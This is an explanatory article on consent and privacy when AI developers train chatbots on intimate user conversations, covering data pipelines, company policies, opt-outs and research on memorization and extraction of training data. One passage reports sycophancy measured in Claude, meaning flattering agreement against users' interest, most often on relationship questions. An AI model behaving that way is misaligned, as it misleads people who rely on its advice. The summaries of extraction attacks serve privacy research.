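# Training AI on emotionally intimate user conversations, and the problem of consent

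## What do people confide in chatbots, and how does it become training data?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, including conversations people have with the chatbots. In most of these conversations, people want practical advice, facts or help with writing. Some contain intimate disclosures, which are things a user tells a chatbot about mental health, sexuality, relationships, abuse or a secret and would not want passed on. A company that trains a model on these disclosures is using words one person typed in private to adjust a product for many millions of strangers. The problem of consent is whether that person agreed to this in any meaningful sense, and the answer depends a good deal on what happens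 to the words.

### One message, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a man drinks on Saturday after fourteen months sober. His sister Marta, who paid for his treatment, does not know. Late at night he types all this into a chatbot, using an ordinary personal account, and asks how to tell her.

The company stores the exchange. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the files that OpenAI releases to users who request their data. These files contain the text of each message and reply, the time, the model used, and a separate list of replies the user rated. So the relapse, the date and Marta's name are stored together under the man's account.

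Software may then filter the text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, describes an internal tool called Privacy Filter, a language model that strips identifying details from messages before other models sort them by topic. The researchers used it to study usage, so this does not establish that OpenAI cleans training text the same way. A filter like this should remove "Marta" but would probably leave the fourteen months, the treatment and the sister who paid for it.

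A person may also read the exchange. OpenAI tells users of its consumer services that authorized staff can look at their content for purposes that include support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. The company asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and staff can read only a small fraction of them, so human review of any one message is only a possibility.

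Developers then select conversations based on what they are trying to improve. A conversation can stand out because the model handles its subject badly or because of how the user reacted. Any recorded sign of the user's reaction, such as a thumbs-up, a longer session or a return visit the next day, is a feedback signal. On Claude's website, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down shares the conversation with Anthropic, according to the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). That includes anything the user wrote about other people, even if he clicked thumbs-up only because the answer was kind.

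OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If the man leaves his account's default settings unchanged, that counts as permission.

### What training does with the words

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Chatterji and colleagues divide training into two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure corrects the weights according to the errors. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use for answering questions. Post-training teaches it to respond well, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically of questions paired with ideal answers.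 In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a second model grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also lists evaluation and improvement after deployment among the stages.

In the simplest case, the developer trains the model on the man's whole exchange with the chatbot, which makes the model very slightly more likely to produce sentences like those in it. For a subject like relapse, though, the developer may want a better answer than the one the chatbot gave. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians working with the company have written ideal responses to mental-health prompts. A developer could similarly pair the man's question with a psychiatrist's reply to make one example for fine-tuning.

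The same message could become a rated example. The developer takes two possible replies, such as one that encourages him to ring Marta in the morning and one that assures him he owes her no explanation, and a person or another model marks the better one. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which replies people prefer. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training. A user's thumbs-up can also feed into this process and so help shape the chatbot's manner.

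Or the message could help train a safety classifier, a program that only sorts text, for example by whether it shows suicidal intent or describes a relapse with no immediate danger. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that some of its failures to block harmful content happened because a classifier underestimated severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. A message about drinking and shame that doesn't mention self-harm is close to the line between those categories, so it is useful for deciding where to draw it. The chatbot itself doesn't have to train on the man's message for this purpose.

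### Memory is a separate system

If the chatbot asks the man a week later how the talk with Marta went, it is using a memory feature, not something learned in training. Many chatbots have this feature, which keeps short notes about a user and supplies them to the model in that user's later chats. The notes don't change the model's weights and aren't used in other users' chats. ChatGPT users can review, edit and delete their memories. Training changes the weights for everyone and produces no list of notes for the man to inspect.

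Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 such notes from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users and found no request from the user to remember anything in 96% of cases. About 35% of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid storing sensitive facts unless the user asks. Notes can also record states of mind, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but almost certainly too few to change the finding that most notes were unrequested. OpenAI has since added safety summaries, which carry signs of risk from one chat into later ones and are limited for now to self-harm and harm to others. Like the notes, these summaries are used as context, which does not in itself involve training.

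Someone who turns off a chatbot's memory may still be supplying training data without realizing it, because memory and training have separate controls. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps and list the memory switch and the training opt-out separately. A ChatGPT user can keep a saved history while opting out of training, though the opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

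### How much of it there is

The developers' own usage studies suggest that confiding makes up a small percentage of chatbot use. Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. They contrast this with a much-quoted 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, in which therapy and companionship came first among uses of generative AI. That ranking drew on posts in places like Reddit and Quora, and they are probably right that it is unrepresentative.

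Figures for Claude are of similar size. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of some 4.5 million conversations as affective, meaning that people sought advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role play out of emotional need. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. People seeking companionship often talked about persistent loneliness or existential dread, and some worked through psychological trauma in very long conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic looked for a broader category, people asking what they should do in their own lives, and found it in about 6% of conversations. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The 2.9% and 6% figures are not directly comparable, because the second study included career and money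 questions and counted each user once.

A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of acute distress, and Kwesi and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly visitors at over 800 million. The table applies the percentages to that figure and, in the last row, to the daily message count for June 2025.

| Measured in ChatGPT | Share | Approximate number |
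|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million a week |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 a week |
| Users with possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million a week |
| Messages on relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | 50 million a day |

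Kwesi and colleagues point out that the number in the first row is several times the volume handled by 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The number is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add about 800,000 people to the count. The groups also overlap, so the rows can't be added together. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but even if they were several times too high, hundreds of thousands of people a week would remain.

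The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. According to newer OpenAI data covered in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the share of work messages on consumer accounts kept falling through December 2025.

Another reason to treat 1.9% as a floor is that the classifier assigns each message to only one topic, so a request for a diet plan that mentions an eating disorder may count as health advice, and a letter to an estranged father as writing. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and everyone who had opted out of training. People with something to hide are presumably more likely to delete conversations and opt out.

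*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) shows how much personal material people include in requests for other things. It examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. More than 70% of queries contained some detectable identifier, even though WildChat's makers had already run one round of removal. One user had pasted in a real passport number. Identifiers appeared in 48% of translation requests, which few people would think of as confiding in anyone. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject that identifier detection does not cover, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

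The 70% figure is far too high as a measure of intimate disclosure. Most of it came from names of people and organizations, and many of those names belonged to characters in stories, which were often erotic. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that people may have used WildChat to keep certain activities off their own accounts. The finding that has held up is that a search for names and addresses misses much of what would embarrass or harm the user.

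*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides better data. It draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of more than a thousand paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, a total of 1.24 million messages. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. Over two-fifths of this information was mundane, covering jobs, education and daily habits. Adding up the paper's categories for mood and personality, mental health, physical health, family and relationships, and sexual life and orientation gives about 23% of the flagged messages, or nearly 8% of all messages. That is four times OpenAI's topic figure, though not all of these messages would count as intimate, since the mood category is broad, and people willing to hand over their whole history for money may be less guarded than most. Disclosures were spread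 almost evenly over time, with an average of 52% falling in the first half of a person's history.

### Why people tell a chatbot

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Few had set out to do so. Most began with work, school or planning and gradually moved on to emotional support. One noticed the change only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Participants repeatedly mentioned money, and some had given up therapy because of its cost or could not find $200 to pay for it. Others had friends to talk to but did not want to wear them out. "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot," said one participant, who added that with a real person they felt judged regardless. The researchers recruited people who already relied on chatbots for emotional support, so the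 interviews explain motives but cannot show how common those motives are.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) quotes a student who told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. The man with the relapse is in a similar position. He could lose Marta's trust if he told her, but that night he can see no harm in telling the chatbot.

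A chatbot's behaviour also affects what people confide. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, cited by Kwesi and colleagues, users disclosed more deeply on sensitive topics when the chatbot offered "disclosures" of its own, much as people do with each other. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research that links human-like features to greater trust and more sensitive disclosure. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. The company observed that this lets people raise difficult subjects without fear of judgement, but may also accustom them to an "endless empathy" that other people seldom provide. Many users also wrongly believe that health-privacy law covers what they type.

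### Why developers want the conversations

OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable in general and safer. The first two claims are easy to believe, because real users bring problems that a developer would not think to invent. The safety argument is strongest for the conversations people would least like a company to use.

People in danger often hint at it rather than say so, or the signs accumulate over a long conversation. To address this, OpenAI measured risks partly with data from real conversations, had clinicians check its definitions of good and bad responses, trained the model further and measured again. It also built long, difficult test conversations from real-world scenarios. Clinicians who compared answers in hard conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from the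 earlier GPT-4o. Without seeing how distressed people write, a developer would have struggled to find these failures or to tell whether it had fixed them.

That is a serious argument, but the evidence for it is limited. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement also reflects every change between the two models, so it doesn't show how much the users' own conversations contributed.

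Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit without training on the conversations themselves. Anthropic used an automated tool to look for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. The tool found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships, and more often when users pushed back. For training, the company wrote artificial scenarios based on the patterns of pushback, had the model answer each one twice, and had another copy of the model grade the answers. It then tested the model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as its predecessor. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say how much of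 the drop came from the new training data. But if the artificial scenarios caused even part of the drop, safety is a stronger reason to study conversations like the man's than to train a model on his sentences.

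## What do the companies' policies allow?

Few users read the documents that let a company train on a message like the man's, and the companies change them often.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, is the most thorough reading of the companies' policies. It covers six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, they hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market between them.

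### The Stanford study

The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to any other policy that covered the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to find documents that appear only during sign-up or in the settings. They collected 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They took their coding categories mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets Californians see, correct and delete personal information and limit the use of sensitive kinds, such as facts about health or sex life. That law barely covers AI training, so they added categories for it. One researcher coded each document and another checked the work. They did not use language models for this because they did not trust them to be accurate enough.

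All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though in May 2025 this was clear only for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, which warns that interactions "may be reviewed and retained" to improve services including AI models. Their summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified". Anthropic counts only because it changed its terms after May 2025, while the paper was awaiting publication. More recently, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) supports the general finding, listing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses.

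Amazon, Meta and OpenAI set no general limit on how long they keep chats. The other three companies delete most chats on a schedule, but all six appeared to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

Only Microsoft described removing specific details from chats before training. It listed names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses, account identifiers and "sensitive personal data", and it excluded the contents of uploaded files. Anthropic and OpenAI said less specifically that they might de-identify personal data, meaning remove information that identifies a person. King and colleagues doubt that even Microsoft's approach is enough, because a conversation contains so much context. For example, it may reveal that someone has HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs. Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats, which raises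 separate legal questions.

A study of policies can show what a company has reserved the right to do. King and colleagues go further and treat "may use" as "does use" unless the company rules it out. That is a sensible way to read a legal document, but it can't show how many chats a company trains on, how it picks them or how well its filters work, which may be better or worse than the policy suggests. King was still making this point in September 2026, when she told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know "what data they're removing".

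Press reports show that human review is a regular part of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta improve their models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Contractors working on Meta's chatbot told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw identifying information, and its reporters identified at least one user from the chats they were shown.

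### The terms company by company

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed terms more recently. The OpenAI entry below is based on its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, and a November copy of its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The Anthropic entry is based on its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), from March, and a July copy of its *How long do you store my data?* For Google and xAI, the best recent source is *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, law professor Christakis's summary of his 2026 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. A dash means the source does not settle the point.

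| Company and chatbot | Date and source | Default and opt-out | Retention | Human review | Sensitive content | Chats used for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | September to November 2026, OpenAI | On; switch in settings | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | Unspecified steps to reduce personal information | Yes, on Free and Go plans |
| Anthropic, Claude | March to July 2026, Anthropic | On unless the user declines; switch in settings | Up to 5 years, de-identified, with training on; 30 days with it off | Yes | Automated filtering or masking | No |
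| Google, Gemini | May 2025, King and colleagues; 2026, Christakis | On; opting out generally ends saved history | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Yes, with a warning on screen | Asks users not to enter confidential information | No |
| Meta, Meta AI | May 2025, King and colleagues; advertising, December 2025 | On; no clear opt-out | No fixed limit | Yes | No filtering described | Yes, with some topics excluded |
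| Microsoft, Copilot | May 2025, King and colleagues | On; opt-out available | Limited for most chats | – | Removes listed identifiers and sensitive data | – |
| Amazon, Nova | May 2025, King and colleagues | On, judging by the chatbot's notice; no opt-out stated | No fixed limit | Possible under the notice | – | – |
| xAI, Grok | 2026, Christakis | On; opt-out available | – | Yes | – | – |

The rows from May 2025 are old for this industry. Even Anthropic's row may be out of date, because ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company terms, recorded eleven new sentences in Anthropic's privacy policy on 12 September 2026.

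Neither comparison covers Character.AI or Replika, which offer chatbots as companions. King and colleagues left out Character.AI along with other firms whose staff a larger company had hired away, and Christakis compared five general-purpose assistants. Companion apps invite intimate disclosure more openly than any product in the table, so leaving them out is a serious gap in this research. Services that offer therapy are subject to different rules.

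### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. The new terms, announced in August, allowed training unless users disabled it, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025).

Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains that new users would set their preference at sign-up and existing users would see a pop-up. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, extended from 28 September, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Wheeler's description is compatible with Anthropic's, because users did face a decision and the terms put the burden on those who objected. Whether accepting a default in this way amounts to consent is a separate question.

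Anthropic's two reasons were that users' data would help future models get better at "coding, analysis, and reasoning" and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate, so that they flagged fewer harmless conversations. Neither reason has much to do with emotional support, but the permission applies equally to debugging sessions and conversations about a divorce, though Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

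The change also tied training to retention. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, and says that the longer period supports model development and safety work. Christakis objects that this makes it hard to decide about training and retention separately, though a user can end the retention early by deleting a conversation. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so someone who added a line to an old conversation about their marriage would have made that conversation subject to the new terms.

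### What an opt-out leaves out

Suppose that on Sunday the man regrets what he typed on Saturday night and turns training off. If he used ChatGPT, he does this by switching off "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI then promises not to train on his new conversations, but the promise doesn't cover Saturday night's. If he used Claude, Anthropic promises to leave both his new and his earlier chats out of future training. That promise doesn't cover training runs already in progress, and models that have already learned from a chat stay as they are.

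He could delete the conversation instead. Both companies say they will then clear it from their systems within 30 days, and Anthropic adds that it will not train future models on a deleted chat. OpenAI makes an exception if the user allowed training and the data has already been de-identified and separated from their account. A copy of what he wrote about the relapse, without his name, could therefore remain after he deletes the conversation, and he would have no obvious way of finding it.

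Rating a reply can allow a company to train on a conversation even if the user has opted out of training. If a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after detaching it from the user's ID. Christakis found that at least two providers let a rating override the account's opt-out for the whole conversation without warning the user.

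Another exception covers conversations that Anthropic's software flags for safety review. Even if the user has refused training, the company may use these conversations to improve how it detects violations of its rules, including by training models for its safeguards team. When the software flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. People who write frankly about self-harm, abuse or sex are presumably more likely than most to be flagged, so the exception probably affects intimate conversations most. It is also the easiest of these exceptions to defend, since its purpose is to detect danger.

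Temporary chats offer the strongest protection available to an ordinary user. OpenAI does not train on them or add them to memory, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google kept Gemini's temporary chats for three days when King and colleagues checked. Anthropic does not use Claude's incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the user has left training on. Users have to choose a temporary chat before they begin, but many disclosures come up partway through a conversation about something else. If a user saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting.

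Google's users can generally keep Gemini chats out of training only by turning off a setting called "Keep Activity", which also stops Gemini from saving most chats. Someone who has spent weeks talking through a bereavement would have to lose the record of those conversations to keep them private. Deleting the chats may not help much either, because Google can keep them for up to three years after the user deletes them if a reviewer has seen them.

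ChatGPT's main switch also has smaller gaps. Voice mode has its own training control, so someone who talks aloud needs to find a second setting. If people use ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only in the browser where they made it. OpenAI may also train on personal-account sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even with the switch off. Few people will confide in a chatbot during a Daybreak session, but the exception shows that OpenAI will let a programme's terms override the general setting.

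### Health features and work accounts

Some health features have separate terms. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical records and wellness apps, in January 2026, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. OpenAI also lists a Health Privacy Notice among its *Terms & policies*. Anthropic has had a Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy since January 2026. The policy covers users who connect outside health apps to Claude and live in US states with consumer health data laws, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

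These terms apply to a feature, and a person can disclose the same facts without using it. The man tells a chatbot about a medical condition in an ordinary chat, so the ordinary terms apply.

Business customers get stronger protection. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its API. Anthropic makes the same promise in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, except for chats submitted as feedback. Large customers can also negotiate for more. Anthropic now lets enterprise customers of its Mythos and Fable models keep prompts and responses on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

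Whether users have privacy by default depends on their type of contract. People who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, or for Claude Pro or Max, are on consumer terms and have to opt out, as free users do. King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default, but that description doesn't fit these subscribers.

OpenAI warns that administrators of a business account may be able to access what its users write. An employee who describes a breakdown to ChatGPT through a work account is better protected from having the conversation used for training, but the employer may be able to read it.

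### Advertising

Turning off training does not turn off advertising, because a company can use a chat to choose an ad without changing the model. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis reports that ad personalization is on by default and, if memory is also on, draws on past chats and stored notes. Dash and colleagues found that those notes can hold health information. When OpenAI announced the test, it said it would not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, but that restriction on placement does not limit what the company uses to select an ad.

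OpenAI's policy also says the company receives information from advertisers about users' purchases. The version dated 30 April 2026 was the first to state this, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The September version keeps that provision and says OpenAI shares "limited information" with selected marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere.

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, at first leaving out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta said it would not show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list resembles the categories that privacy laws treat as sensitive. It doesn't include debt, divorce or bereavement,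 though many people would mind just as much if an ad reflected what they had said about those subjects.

Other companies have so far kept ads out of their chatbots. Anthropic restated in July 2026 that Claude had no ads, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said early that year that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. These statements are about current products, and the companies can revise them.

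All five providers in Christakis's study promise not to sell users' data. He takes the promise seriously but points out that it covers little. A company that keeps it may still share conversations with hosting firms, review contractors and customer-support vendors, usually under contracts that limit how they use the data. It may also transfer conversations to a buyer if the company is sold.

### Proposals for a stronger private mode

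Christakis argues that warnings can't fix this, because the companies tell people not to share sensitive information while building products that encourage them to share it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health and mental wellbeing. The provider would not train on sealed conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions set out in advance. It would not show ads in them or use them to target ads elsewhere, and it would delete them quickly by default. Staff could read a sealed conversation only under defined criteria. The provider would record each access, and independent reviewers would check the records periodically.

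The chatbot could still remember earlier sealed conversations, in a separate store that the user could inspect and erase. This memory would be the main practical advantage over a temporary chat. Someone managing depression over several months needs the chatbot to remember what they said last week, and currently gets that by using an ordinary chat under the usual terms.

Parts of the technology exist. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests on servers designed to prevent Apple from seeing or keeping the data. Meta has described a similar system for processing WhatsApp messages. King and colleagues also mention, among other options, Proton's chatbot, which keeps no logs of conversations, and models that people can run on their own computers. With these designs, privacy depends less on a company keeping its word. They also make it harder for the company to study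 failures in the conversations where failures do the most harm, which is presumably why Christakis allows safety exceptions. The protection the seal offered would depend largely on how broadly a provider defined those exceptions.

A sealed mode also works only if people turn it on, and those who drift into confiding, as most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants did, would have no reason to do so at the start. A provider could have the chatbot offer to seal a conversation once it turned personal, including everything said so far, but the software would sometimes miss that turn. A general rule would therefore probably protect more people than a special mode. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for all training on chats, and developers to filter personal information out of those chats by default.

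Some of Christakis's smaller recommendations would help without any new infrastructure. Companies could let users turn off training without losing their history or accepting longer retention, which would end the trade-off in Gemini. They could honor an opt-out even when the user rates a response. They could tell users when a person will review their conversation, or keep a log of these reviews that users can check.

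Proposals for overseeing Sealed Mode range from companies' own declarations to certification by data protection authorities. Christakis does not choose between them, but he insists on some independent check. Without one, users would again rely on a promise the company could rewrite, as Anthropic did in 2025.

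## Can a trained model reveal what a user confided?

Deleting a conversation doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Usually the conversation has only shifted billions of weights very slightly, and nobody could trace the change back to a person. But sometimes a model memorizes part of its training data, storing the text closely enough that someone could reproduce it or detect that the model trained on it.

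### What an outsider could learn

Extraction means recovering training text from a model by querying it. Someone who extracted the relapsed man's message could learn that he drank after fourteen months sober and hid it from his sister. How easy this is depends on what the attacker must already know. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) calls memorization verbatim if the attacker needs the exact words that preceded the detail in training, associative if a clue such as the person's name is enough, and extractable if a general request brings the detail out. An ex-partner or employer knows a person's name but not the wording of the conversation, so associative memorization is the main worry for someone who has confided in a chatbot.

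Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the text, or something close to it, so the test yields no new words, but it can reveal where the text came from. If a crisis service fine-tuned a model only on its own chats, proving that a message was in the training data would show that its author had contacted the service. The same finding about ChatGPT would reveal much less, because hundreds of millions of people use it, though it could help confirm that a leaked screenshot was genuine. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) defines memorization broadly enough to cover these cases. Under its definition, a model has memorized an example if someone can tell from the model whether it trained on that example.

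### Measuring how well a model knows a secret

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called exposure. It is more sensitive than asking a model for a secret and seeing whether it appears, which would miss a lot. A researcher makes up a random secret, such as a six-digit code, and plants it in the training data. After training, the researcher has the model score every code that could have been planted and lists them from most to least probable. The planted code's place in that list is its rank.

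exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a million six-digit codes, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10, or about 10. A model that had learned nothing about the code would on average rank it halfway down the list, giving an exposure of about 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker working down the list would need.

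A code can rank first without the model ever producing it in ordinary use. In one test, the model gave the highest probability to a wrong first digit, although the whole planted number outranked every other number. An attacker using a better search would still have found it. When Carlini and colleagues planted nine-digit numbers, for which the maximum exposure is about 30, their search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Measuring exposure requires a list of alternatives, and nobody can list everything the man might have confessed. Exposure therefore shows how readily a model stores arbitrary details, but doesn't directly measure how much of a confession would leak.

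The original experiments gave very different results for small and large datasets. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news, plus one sentence they had added containing a social security number. The model could complete the number from its first few digits. The sentence appeared once in the data, but training went over the data several times. They also trained separate models on the mailboxes of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails became public, and extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they tested.

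Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, was trained on the emails of millions of people and was far less revealing. Phrases planted at a rate of one in a billion showed negligible exposure, and even a phrase planted 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10, too low for it to be extracted. A general-purpose chatbot is more like Smart Compose in this respect, while a small company's companion app could be closer to the Enron mailboxes.

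### Extraction from released models

In 2021, Carlini and different co-authors extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 just by querying the model, and some of the passages were rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that the passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to extract training text from ChatGPT, despite its closed interface and its training in how to behave.

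Researchers have since become stricter about what counts as extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that ChatGPT will repeat a passage on request, whether or not the passage was in its training data. To show memorization, researchers need to compare the model's behaviour on training text and on similar text it never trained on. They can often do this with web pages and books, but usually not with private conversations, because only the company knows which ones it used.

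### A test with planted conversations

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models and adding conversations to the data. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on the same text with additions, including chat logs, biographies and passages from books. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear between 1 and 256 times or to be held back for comparison, so differences between these groups reflect how often a model saw the text.

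The chats came from a dataset in which paid workers talked while playing assigned characters, such as a dancer who hates country music. The researchers gave one speaker in each chat an invented username. They planted the chat but not the character description, then tested whether the model could connect the two.

Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as they would by guessing. They did better when given a description and ten usernames, but their best result, for chats planted 64 times, was 34%, against 10% for guessing. The models had clearly memorized the chats, but had formed little usable link between the username and the kind of person who wrote them.

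That is fairly reassuring for someone who has confided once, but Wei and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because a better attack might find more. The characters' tastes and hobbies are also less distinctive than a real account of abuse or addiction.

Biographies, which state facts about a person outright, were easier to exploit. When a biography had appeared just 16 times in training, one of the 8-billion-parameter models could almost always pick out a missing detail if given the rest of the text. Attacks succeeded far less often when the attacker knew only the person's name. Details were still recoverable when Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, name-only attacks on the larger model worked better when it was trained on rewordings than on exact copies. Conversations with a chatbot can repeat details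 in a similar way, since someone who talks about the same marriage for months will rarely repeat a sentence but will keep returning to the same names and events.

### Fine-tuning on conversations

Wei and colleagues planted their text in pre-training data. A company can also use conversations for fine-tuning, where the dataset is much smaller. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied this with medical and legal questions from Reddit. They gave each person asking an invented identity and extended each question into a longer conversation in which the chatbot used the person's details, for instance to draft an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned several models on these conversations.

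The researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the medical conversations. Given only a person's name, the attack made 50 guesses at their email address, which included the right one about 16% of the time. It succeeded 8% of the time on the same model before fine-tuning, because many people's email addresses contain their names, so about half of the apparent leakage was guesswork. Dates of birth are much harder to guess, and the attack found them only 0.2% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, and success with email addresses rose from about 5% to 13%. That attack relied on a developer interface that shows the probabilities of likely next words, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

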